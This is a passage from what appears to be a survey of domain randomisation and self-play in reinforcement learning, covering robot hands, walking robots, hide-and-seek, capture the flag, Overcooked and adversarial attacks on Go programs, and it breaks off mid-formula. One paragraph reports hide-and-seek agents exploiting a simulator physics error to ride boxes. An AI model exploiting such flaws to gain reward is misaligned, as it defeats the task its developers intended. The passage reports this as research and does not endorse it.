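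The researchers multiplied the block's dimensions by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, the masses of the block and the hand's parts by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and the damping of the joints by 0.3 to 3. They centred many of these ranges on values they had measured. They also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as delayed actions, slack in the motors, tracking markers that briefly disappear, and small random pushes on the block. They withheld the readings from the hand's touch sensors from the policy, instead of randomising them, because they couldn't simulate them well.

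To find out what each group of changes contributed, they trained five policies, four with something left out, and ran each ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials in case the hand changed during the experiment.

| Training simulation | Median targets reached | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| No noise in observations | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
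| No randomised physics | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| No randomisation at all | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

Six of the ten trials with full randomisation beat the best trial without randomised physics, so luck in individual trials is unlikely to explain the difference. But each row comes from a single trained policy, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

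Observation noise made the least difference, probably because the motion-capture system that tracked the block was very precise. With cameras, which are less accurate, leaving out the noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Randomisation helps most when it covers an error that the real system has.

Full randomisation increased the simulated experience needed to learn to turn the block from about 3 years to about 100, and the computing time from 1.5 hours to 50. The policy still performed much worse on the real hand, reaching a median of 13 targets compared with 50 in simulation. The median on the real hand was 5 with an eight-sided prism, and with a ball the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that they may have failed with the ball because they hadn't randomised any settings related to rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to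 details the simulator left out, such as screw holes in the hand.

The benefit can be much smaller in other set-ups. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tested policies on types of hand they had not trained with. On the Shadow hand, which OpenAI used, randomisation raised the success rate from 80.1% to 85.7% and the average number of consecutive reorientations from 3.6 to 4.4.

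### Ranges that widen during training

Choosing ranges by hand took OpenAI's team months of trial and error. For their next task, turning the faces of a Rubik's cube, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, works as follows:

1. Start with one simulation, set to values measured on the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
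2. About half the time, draw all properties from their current ranges and train on the result.
3. The rest of the time, fix one property at the upper or lower end of its range, draw the others as usual, and record how many targets the policy reaches.
4. After 240 such results for one end of a range, take their average. If it is at least 20 targets, move that end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move it back.

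This is a curriculum, because the simulation gets more varied only as the policy improves. To test whether gradual widening mattered, the researchers also trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of four different widths. In simulated tests, the policy trained on widening ranges improved much faster than any of these, and training took longer with wider fixed ranges.

They then returned to the block and tested policies on the real hand, again with ten trials each. The simulated scores below come from 500 trials in simulations with manually set ranges.

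| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic ranges, 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days, because they differed only in their ranges. The policy with hand-set ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, where the test matched its training distribution, but the policy with automatic ranges reached about five times as many targets on the real hand. Choosing between them by simulated score would therefore have meant choosing the worse policy for the real robot. The other rows are weaker evidence about variety, because the policies with wider ranges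 had also trained for longer.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy had to carry them out with one hand. The test sequence was as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube and required 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 steps in total. The policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 successful steps over ten trials, and one trained for the same amount with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. The best policy trained for several months, accumulating roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, and averaged 26.8. It completed at least half the sequence in six of ten trials. Two of those six completed all of it, and another ended one step short.

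In those trials, a specially built cube measured the angles of its own faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles as well, it averaged 12.8 steps, reached the halfway point twice and never finished. With equal training, automatic ranges gave a modest gain on this task, so the two complete solutions depended a good deal on the scale of training.

Randomisation had its largest effect on the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. When trained without randomised images, the network had an average orientation error of about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Training with them changed the errors to 6.5 and 7.8 degrees, which made the network slightly less accurate in simulation but usable on the robot.

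Akkaya and colleagues also wanted to cover effects that nobody had thought to list. They disturbed the simulation with small neural networks with random weights, and found that this worked better than training a network to be as disruptive as possible. They attribute this to the greater diversity of disturbances that random networks produce.

### Why a policy needs memory

A policy that receives only the current observation can't tell a slippery block from a rough one until the block is already slipping, so it has to act in a way that works tolerably for both. A policy with memory can use the block's earlier motion to adjust its actions.

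Suppose the right action is a number equal to the hidden friction value x, and the loss at each step is the squared error. If x is uniformly distributed over a range of width w with midpoint m, a fixed action a has an average loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-x)^2\right] = (a-m)^2 + \frac{w^2}{12}$$

The best fixed action is therefore the midpoint of the range. For a range of width w, its average loss is w²/12, so increasing the width from 1 to 3 makes the loss nine times as large, from 0.083 to 0.75.

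Suppose the policy has a memory and can work out x from the first 5 steps of a 100-step episode. Even on the wide range, it then loses about 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 over the episode, compared with 75 for the fixed action. That is also less than the 8.3 that a fixed action loses on the narrow range. Memory therefore greatly reduces the loss from using a wide range, provided that the policy can identify the hidden property quickly and can recover from early mistakes.

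With squared error, widening the range equally on both sides doesn't change the best fixed action. In practice, though, errors in one direction often do more harm than errors in the other. A walking robot falls if its policy overestimates grip, but only walks slowly if the policy underestimates it. Suppose a policy loses 9 points per unit for overestimating x and 1 point per unit for underestimating it. The best fixed action is then the value with a tenth of the range below it, which is 1.6 for a range from 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.8 for a range from 0.5 to 3.5. On a real robot with x = 2, the policy trained on the narrow range loses 0.4 points at every step. The policy trained on the wide range loses 1.2, because it guards against slippery floors that the robot will never meet.

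In OpenAI's 2018 experiments with a robot hand, a policy with recurrent memory reached a median of 13 targets, while two versions without memory reached 3.5 and 3. The researchers ran these trials at different times, so changes in the hardware may account for part of the difference. In simulation without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well, so memory was useful for coping with varied physics rather than for learning the task itself. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which reproduced the task in a faster simulator, also found that recurrent networks reached more targets.

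A policy could use its memory for something other than identifying the physics, so both OpenAI teams examined what the memory contained. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that after 5 seconds of simulated handling, they could predict from the memory with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Akkaya and colleagues repeated this with four policies trained on increasingly wide ranges, and the accuracy rose from 68% to 83%. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, which may explain some of the increase.

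Akkaya and colleagues then interfered with the policy's memory in 10,000 simulated trials with the Rubik's cube. Later flips settled at about 4 seconds each, but the first took about 1.6 seconds longer, partly because the cube started in a random position. When the researchers erased the memory mid-trial, with the cube already well placed, the next flip was slow again. When they changed the physics and left the memory alone, the policy dropped the cube more often for a while, probably because it was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics.

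### Walking robots

Legged robots meet more varied conditions than a robot hand in a laboratory cage, and several teams have tested them outdoors. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) used a policy that relies on a history of the robot's own movements to cross difficult ground without cameras. According to Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, that system still depended on hand-designed leg movements and a separate model of the motors. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, uses neither, and treats identifying hidden physics as a separate learning problem.

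Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, an encoder compresses 17 hidden conditions, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into 8 numbers that the policy receives as input. The encoder and policy are trained together, so the encoder learns which information is useful for walking. A real robot can't look up these conditions, so in the second phase another network learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. If a joint moves less than usual for a given command, that is evidence about the load or the ground.

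The estimate doesn't need to identify the true cause. For example, a heavy load and weak motors may affect the robot's movement in the same way and call for the same correction. The researchers also trained the estimator on runs in which the policy acted on the estimator's own poor early estimates. Runs that used only the correct values would have contained only good walking, leaving the estimator unprepared for the stumbles that follow a wrong estimate.

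During training, the coefficient of friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 and the payload from 0 to 6 kilograms, half the weight of the 12-kilogram robot. The ground was uneven and randomly generated, like the courses of Heess and colleagues. On the real robot, the policy walked across sand, mud, tall grass and a dirt pile without a failure. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail. Training had included no steps, vegetation or sinking ground, but these may have affected the robot's legs in ways similar to the slippery and uneven ground used in training.

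*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) went further and randomised the robot's body. Its simulator generates two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots with different joints, proportions and masses, none of them copied from a commercial model. One policy controls them all. It receives no description of the robot's body and has to infer it from what happens when the robot moves. The policy's memory can reach back about 18 seconds, compared with half a second for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and is kept when the robot falls and starts again.

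The researchers tested the policy on simulated versions of ten real robots that it had not trained on, with 1,000 environments for each. The score, from 0 to 1, measures progress towards a goal.

| Policy | Average score on ten new robots |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Policy told the body's layout, with a short memory | 0.78 |
| Simpler recurrent network, same training | 0.37 |
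| Separate specialist for each robot | 0.99 |

The simpler recurrent network did badly even though it trained on the same generated bodies, so variety wasn't enough without a network that could use it. Giving a policy the body's layout didn't make up for a short memory either. On a two-legged robot without ankle joints, the short-memory policy that received the layout scored 0.07, while LocoFormer scored 0.87 immediately and 0.96 after 5 seconds of practice.

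Liu and colleagues also ran the policy on four real robots, two of them humanoids. In demonstrations, it walked on three legs after they locked one knee, which training had not included, and switched from rolling to walking after they locked the wheels. The scores in the table come from simulation, so they are better evidence of how well the policy adapts to new bodies than of how reliably it works on hardware.

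### A robot that walked without randomisation

Some policies transfer to a real robot without varied physics in training. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics, and the policies worked on the real robot straight away. An earlier team had used randomised physics to train the same gaits for the same model of robot, but its policies needed extra adaptation on the real machine.

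In simulation, the pacing policies could carry an extra load of about 20 kilograms and tolerate a delay of 17 milliseconds between observation and action, although training had included neither. The real errors were much smaller. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically within 5% of the true value, and the delay was usually under 4 milliseconds. In hardware tests of one policy per gait, the trotting robot carried 10 kilograms and the pacing robot 8. The simulator overestimated the load the pacing robot could carry, but 8 kilograms was still well above the typical error in body mass.

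Xie and colleagues then investigated why the earlier attempt had failed. They trained one set of policies without an estimate of the robot's velocity, and another with motors that hold their position four times as stiffly. Both sets failed on the real robot, whether or not training randomised the physics. Without the velocity estimate, the robot couldn't control its sideways drift and often fell over. With stiff motors, it depended on its feet touching the ground at exactly the expected moment. Xie and colleagues conclude that randomising physics was neither necessary nor sufficient for policies to work on this robot.

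Randomising the physics also lowered the top speed of policies trained with the original design, from 1.1 metres per second to 0.9. We would expect this from the lopsided friction example, because these policies had no memory. Randomising one property did help when the simulator was seriously wrong about it. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle a delay of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot.

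These results don't contradict those from the robot hand. A robot walking at moderate speed can recover from a slightly misplaced foot, and the Laikago policies also had a rough sketch of each gait to follow. A hand that turns a block depends on friction at several moving contacts, and its simulator was only a coarse approximation. Xie and colleagues expect larger errors for running and jumping. They point out that walking policies that do need randomisation mostly need it for the terrain, which varies in the real world, and less for the robot's body, which stays roughly the same.

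### Measuring the machine instead

Instead of covering an unknown value with a range, the developer can measure it through system identification. The developer sends commands to the real machine, records what it does, and adjusts the simulator until it responds in the same way. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier projects that fitted a model of a robot's motors to recorded data, in one case with a neural network. They object that the developer has to collect new data for every new set-up.

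Akkaya and colleagues measured how much a better simulator can help. They recorded the real hand's joints while it followed a series of commands, then corrected the simulator's tendons and tuned its joints to match. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations over ten trials on the real hand, and one trained in the corrected simulator averaged 14.3. The experiment didn't test measurement and randomisation each on its own, so it doesn't show that measuring the hand could replace randomisation.

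A measurement can also go out of date. When the team retested its 2018 block-turning policy a year later, it reached an average of 4.0 targets, down from 18.8, presumably because parts of the hand had changed. Hardware that wears and gets repaired needs either repeated measurement or a policy that tolerates some change.

Developers can measure each property where possible, centre its randomisation range on the result, and make the range only as wide as the remaining uncertainty. To decide which properties need a range at all, they can do as Xie and colleagues did and train a policy without randomisation, then change one property at a time in simulation until the policy fails. For example, a policy that tolerates a delay of 17 milliseconds doesn't need delay randomisation if the real delay is 4 milliseconds, but does if it might be 25. Testing one property at a time can miss failures caused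 by combinations. A robot that copes with a heavy load and with weak motors separately may still fall when it has both.

### When theory predicts that randomisation will transfer

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) gives conditions under which randomised training is guaranteed to produce a policy that does well on the real machine. Performance is measured by regret, which is the policy's shortfall on the real machine against the best policy for that machine. A policy can have high regret even when there is no gap between its simulated and real performance, because it may do equally badly in both.

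The core of the proof assumes that there are M simulators and that one of them matches the real machine, but nobody knows which. Suppose some policy has a shortfall of at most C in every simulator, for instance because it spends its first steps identifying the simulator and then acts optimally. Randomised training looks for the policy with the best average performance over all M simulators, so the total shortfall of the policy it finds can't exceed M × C. No single shortfall can be negative, so the one on the real machine can't exceed M × C either.

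How small C can be depends on how easily the simulators can be told apart. If they are clearly distinguishable, the shortfall grows only with a power of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in an episode. If some are nearly identical, it grows roughly with the square root of H, and Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can do better than this in the worst case. The shortfall per step then shrinks as 1/√H, so it is about a tenth as large in an episode of 10,000 steps as in one of 100. A policy without memory has no such guarantee, because it can keep making the same mistake until the episode ends.

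For properties with continuous ranges, such as friction, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real machine. If "close" means within a particular tenth of each of five independent ranges, that probability is 1 in 100,000. Doubling the width of all five ranges makes the probability 32 times smaller and the main term 32 times larger. The actual loss may grow much less, but the calculation is a reason to leave out ranges that serve no purpose. If a range misses the real value by a wide margin, the probability is zero and the bound no longer gives a guarantee. Recorded data from the real machine could help place the ranges, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses randomisation in that setting, using the same measure of regret.

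Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the best possible policy with memory, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time on average. The second assumption rules out permanent damage. A policy that has to drop a block once to learn how slippery it is can pick up a new one and continue, but a delivery car that slides off a bridge while learning about ice can't recover. Without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the episode.

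The assumption that some simulator matches the real machine is never exactly true. For example, OpenAI's simulator applied force directly to the hand's joints, while tendons move the joints of the real hand, and no choice of mass and friction can remove that difference. Random pushes and delays may bring the simulated behaviour close enough, but a developer can't check this with the theorem and still has to run trials on the hardware.

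## Varying the other agents in the simulation

Friction and payload can change from one episode to the next, but unlike other agents, they don't react to the policy. When the delivery car edges out of a side street, an approaching driver may brake, swerve or speed up, and the car should respond differently to each. Training with a wider variety of drivers therefore exposes the policy to situations that varying the road surface can't produce.

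The rule another agent follows can be part of the context c, like the map, because it stays the same for a whole episode even though the agent's actions don't. Write S(π′, π, m) for the average return when policy π shares map m with an agent that follows policy π′. A developer can vary the map, the other agent or both:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi'}\left[S(\pi', \pi, m)\right]$$

In self-play, the other agents use the current policy or an earlier version of it, so they improve as the policy does, and nobody has to design them. However, the policy only encounters behaviour that its own training has produced.

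How much variety self-play gives depends on the game. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player earns more by exploiting the opponent's habits, which pushes the opponent to change them. In a cooperative game, once two partners have found one way of working together, neither gains by trying another on its own, so self-play stops producing new behaviour.

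### Wrestling with earlier versions

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in four contests: a race to opposite goals, a race past a blocker, sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Winners generally gained 1,000 points and losers lost 1,000. An untrained body almost never wins by moving at random, so the researchers first added rewards for basics such as standing and moving, then phased them out over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training.

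The agents learned several tactics that none of the rewards specified. A humanoid blocker raised its arm, and the runner learned to duck. Kickers moved quickly left and right in front of the goalkeeper before shooting. In one sumo run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

Training against only the latest version of the opponent can make a policy cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock loses to one that learns paper, which loses to one that learns scissors, which loses to rock again. Each switch beats the latest opponent, but after three switches the policy is back where it started. If opponents come equally from all three versions, no throw has an advantage, so the policy gains nothing by switching.

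Bansal and colleagues compared four ways to choose opponents for sumo. They matched the four policies against each other at many points in training. The figures are average win rates in per cent, and the other matches were losses or draws.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25 | 34 |
| Last 20% of training so far | 40 | 36 |
| Last half of training so far | 63 | 36 |
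| All of training so far | 35 | 50 |

Training against only the latest opponent gave the lowest win rate for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best choice of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that very early humanoids make poor opponents because they fall over within a few steps, whereas an ant that moves at random is still hard to push out of a small ring. More varied opponents help only if the policy can learn from them, just as it gains nothing from game levels it always solves.

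Earlier versions of a policy also resemble each other. After long training, policies did well against the kind of opponent they had trained against but poorly against others, such as opponents from a run with a different random seed. The researchers therefore trained three policies at once and drew opponents from current and earlier versions of all three. The best humanoid from this pool clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained separately. For ants, the pool made little difference, perhaps because separate runs produced similar behaviour.

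The surroundings had to vary too. When the ball always started in the same place, kickers learned to kick it only from there. When the positions of the ball and the players varied widely from the beginning of training, the kickers didn't learn to kick at all. Gradually increasing the variation solved both problems, much as widening the randomisation ranges did for OpenAI's robot hand.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether wrestling skills carry over to a task without an opponent. They exposed a humanoid trained in sumo to gusts of wind, which it had never encountered in training, and compared it with one trained only to walk. In the weakest of five winds, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. This doesn't show that competition was necessary, because the wrestler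 had practised staying upright while being pushed and the walker hadn't. A walker trained with random pushes would have been a better comparison.

### Hide-and-seek

In Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the contest was hide-and-seek between teams of one to three agents, in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Hiders earned 1 point per step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. During the first 40% of each episode, only the hiders could move and nobody scored. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so. Their strategies developed in six stages:

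1. Seekers chase, and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place.
3. About 75 million episodes later, seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Another 10 million episodes later, hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.
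6. Hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

Agents can ride a box because the simulator lets them push themselves along even when their feet are off the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. Agents that train by competing therefore learn to exploit errors in the simulator as readily as they learn tactics.

Baker and colleagues then made the environment less varied, with these results:

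| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | Random | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | Random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Fixed | 2 |

With random walls, the agents reached all six stages even when the teams and boxes didn't vary. Without walls, they reached four stages when team size varied and two when it didn't. In the two-stage runs with random starting positions, hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields instead of building shelters.

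This supports varying the environment, but removing the walls also removes structures that hiders can build against. A test with a fixed set of walls would separate the two effects. The closest test is a simpler version of the game with fixed inner walls, one ramp, two boxes and only the doors moving. Agents in that version still went through four similar stages, from chasing to defending against ramps. A suitable layout can therefore produce a lot of new behaviour with little randomness.

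The researchers tested generalisation separately from new behaviour. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were more hiders (four to six) or ramps (three to four) than in training. Extra boxes made even less difference.

The results were weaker on five new tasks, for which the policies received further training. The hide-and-seek policies did slightly better than both untrained networks and networks trained to explore on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and moving boxes to marked sites. On a counting task, they did slightly worse than the networks trained to explore. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than untrained networks, even though they had already practised building shelters.

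On the two box-arranging tasks, policies from the first stage, before the agents used tools, did about as well as policies from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are too entangled with the rest of the network for further training to reuse them easily. An impressive strategy in one game is therefore weak evidence that a policy has a skill it can use elsewhere.

### A new map for every match

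In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues varied teammates, opponents and maps together. They trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*, where each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Each match used a newly generated map and players drawn from the 30 agents, preferably of similar skill. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's points, and trained for about 450,000 matches.

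The researchers then held a tournament on maps that neither the agents nor the human players had seen. On average, a team of two experienced humans captured 16 fewer flags per match than a team of two agents. The agents also played well alongside humans, although they had never trained with human teammates. Humans beat a team of two agents only when paired with an agent, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

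Some of this advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate aim. The agents responded to an opponent's appearance in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit their target 80% of the time, compared with 48%. The agents still won more often than humans after the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a similar level.

In a tougher test, two professional game testers played against the same pair of agents for twelve hours, looking for weaknesses. By the end, the testers won 25% of matches and drew about 6%. The agents were fairly robust to opponents who had time to study them, at least when those opponents were human. Jaderberg and colleagues didn't train a comparable population on a single map, so the results don't show how much of this robustness came from varying the maps and how much from varying the other players.

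### Changing the game as well

Agents trained on capture the flag learn only one game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulator from the AI company DeepMind that varies the goals as well as the other players. Each task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. A goal consists of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, joined by "and" and "or". Each agent receives only its own goal. Worlds of one size alone, nine tiles by nine, have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

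The researchers trained five generations of agents. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of other players for the next, so the pool became more varied and more skilled. The final test had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven sets of other players, for 11,746 held-out tasks.

The best agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. A human couldn't solve the remaining tasks either, for instance because they required making an unwilling opponent pick something up. An agent could earn some reward by meeting its goal for a single moment in a two-minute episode, so a stricter measure compares its score with the best score that a mixture of trained agents achieved on the same game. The best agent scored at least 82% of that reference on nine in ten games, and at least 112% on half of them.

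The agent could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of training. Hide-and-seek mostly combined familiar goals in a new way, since the agent had already practised seeing an opponent in games where the opponent had a goal other than hiding. Handling new combinations is still useful, because no developer can train on all of them.

Some hand-made tasks differed more from the training tasks. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a layout the training generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab with a gadget and walked up it. This was a single episode and involved some luck. In another task, modelled on rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere, which the purple one beats. The agent learned to steal the yellow sphere,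 which worked, but it didn't use the rule to find the simpler response of going for the purple one.

A vast set of tasks wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers sampled tasks without filtering for suitable difficulty, the score at the tenth percentile of games fell by about 65%.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), introduced an agent called AdA and an extended XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The rules of this world also vary. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a new object, and the simulator may hide this rule from the agent. The agent gets several tries at each task. Its memory carries over between tries, but its network weights don't change, so it has to experiment on the first tries and use what it finds on the later ones.

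On new tasks designed by hand, AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players. In the reported experiments, performance improved with the size and complexity of the set of training tasks, the size of the network and the length of its memory. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt, while networks that could look back at specific past observations succeeded. As with LocoFormer's robot bodies, more varied training helped only when the policy had enough memory to work out which variation it was facing.

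### Many partners or many kitchens

Cooperation needs a different kind of variety. Suppose two delivery cars meet at a bridge that is wide enough for one. Self-play could produce the convention "northbound goes first" or "southbound goes first", and either works perfectly between copies of the same policy. If both conventions are equally likely in each training run, cars from two separate runs will agree only half the time. If the cars need conventions for three independent choices like this, they will agree on all three only one time in eight.

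The usual remedy is to train with many partners, so that the policy meets both conventions. Jha and colleagues tested the alternative of keeping a single partner, a copy of the policy itself, and changing the environment in every episode. In the notation above, the two approaches maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[S(\pi', \pi, m)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[S(\pi, \pi, m)\right]$$

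where the first keeps the map m fixed and the second replaces the partner π′ with π.

Training on new maps probably helps agents work with new partners because many conventions depend on details of one map. "The red player takes the upper square" stops working when the squares move, whereas "take the square your partner isn't heading for" works on any map and with almost any partner. But a convention that works on every map can survive. For example, rotating the maps at random would break "northbound goes first" but not "the heavier car goes first".

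Jha and colleagues began with a small grid game in which two agents must enter different squares. Agents trained by self-play on one layout failed with unfamiliar partners even on that layout. Agents trained with many partners did better there, but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained on many layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they hadn't trained on, where perfect play would score 0.955.

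They then used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Their generator can make about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The researchers trained every method for 3 billion steps and tested each with partners from separate training runs. In 100 new kitchens, two methods designed to cope with unfamiliar partners, but trained in one kitchen, scored zero every time because they had learned where to walk in that particular kitchen.

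That comparison favours the policy trained in many kitchens, because the other methods had trained only in the game's five standard kitchens. But the policy also scored higher than they did in those five kitchens when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners, even though its training had left those kitchens out. Training it for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen raised its score there but lowered its score in the 100 new ones.

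Simulated partners trained by the same method may share habits, so Jha and colleagues also paired policies trained by different methods, and those trained in many kitchens again did better. They also recruited 80 people to play with the policies in two of the standard kitchens. The policy trained in many kitchens did better than one trained with a population of partners, but worse than one trained by E3T, which uses the test kitchen and a partner whose actions are partly random. But people rated the policy trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It also bumped into them least, though it may have lost points by moving out of their way.

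These results favour training a robot with varied partners in a single kitchen if it will work only in that kitchen and the goal is to make as much soup as possible. Varying the kitchen is essential if the robot has to work in kitchens it hasn't seen. The experiment didn't include training with many partners in many kitchens, which would be the natural choice for a developer with enough resources. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work on competitive games in which focusing on only one kind of variety could be worse than considering both. They also cite an *Overcooked* study in which the varied kitchens included impossible ones and the policies cooperated poorly with new partners in new kitchens.

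### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play has produced Go programs far stronger than any human, but it can still leave them with weaknesses, even though Go is zero-sum and self-play should therefore keep exposing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the best of these programs. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders, even though they weren't good at Go.

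The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying flaw.

A position that comes up in one self-play game in a million has almost no effect on the average result, so training hardly corrects mistakes there. But an opponent that can steer the game into such a position would win almost every time. More self-play doesn't help much if both players continue to avoid that position.

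Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs: training on hand-made examples of positions that attackers exploit, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original attack, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples rather than the general pattern. Tseng and colleagues identify two main gaps, a lack of diversity in training and defences that don't generalise efficiently.

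These programs still beat almost everyone who plays Go normally, so how much a blind spot matters depends on who will look for it. Most drivers have no interest in defeating a delivery car, but a thief might, and could discover that the car always stops for a traffic cone in an empty street. Testing the car with more ordinary drivers probably wouldn't reveal this. A developer who expects such opponents can train an opposing agent against the finished policy, as the Go researchers did, and count how often it succeeds.

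## Simulated driving trips and transfer to new cities

Developers who train a driving policy in simulation must choose how many streets to use, how much to vary the car's physics, and how to control the other vehicles. Self-play, in which copies of the policy drive the other vehicles, is a popular choice. But driving is largely cooperative because both drivers lose in a collision, so self-play tends to settle on a single way of driving. Several recent simulators therefore give each driver different priorities, so that some copies drive carefully and others take risks.

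### How a simulator builds a trip

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe the process step by step. They work at the University of Tartu in Estonia and hope to run a self-driving car in that city, so they train on its map, which has 436 km of drivable lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds, and the simulator builds it from these parts:

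| Part of the trip | What the simulator chooses |
|---|---|
| Place | A random square of the city, 200 metres on each side |
| Vehicles | 32, at least 15 metres apart, with sizes from a bicycle to a bus; 10% start parked |
| Goals | Up to 8 waypoints for each vehicle, about 5 seconds apart |
| Obstacles | Up to 48 more stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths |
| Traffic lights | All off in half the episodes; otherwise each starts in a random state and changes at random times |
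| Physics | Friction from 0.7 to 1.3; steering and acceleration 10% weaker to 10% stronger than commanded |
| Reward weights | A separate set for each vehicle |

One policy drives all the moving vehicles. The simulator gives it the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, along with 200 nearby pieces of road and its next two waypoints, but no camera images. Leaving out images makes the simulation fast enough to fit many years of driving into a few days. The policy doesn't observe the friction or the strength of its steering. It can't learn a fixed cycle for the traffic lights, and a green light doesn't guarantee that crossing traffic has a red one.

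The reward weights determine how much each driver cares about safety, comfort and the rules. Reaching a waypoint always earns 0.25. Hitting another vehicle at a speed of v metres per second costs

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

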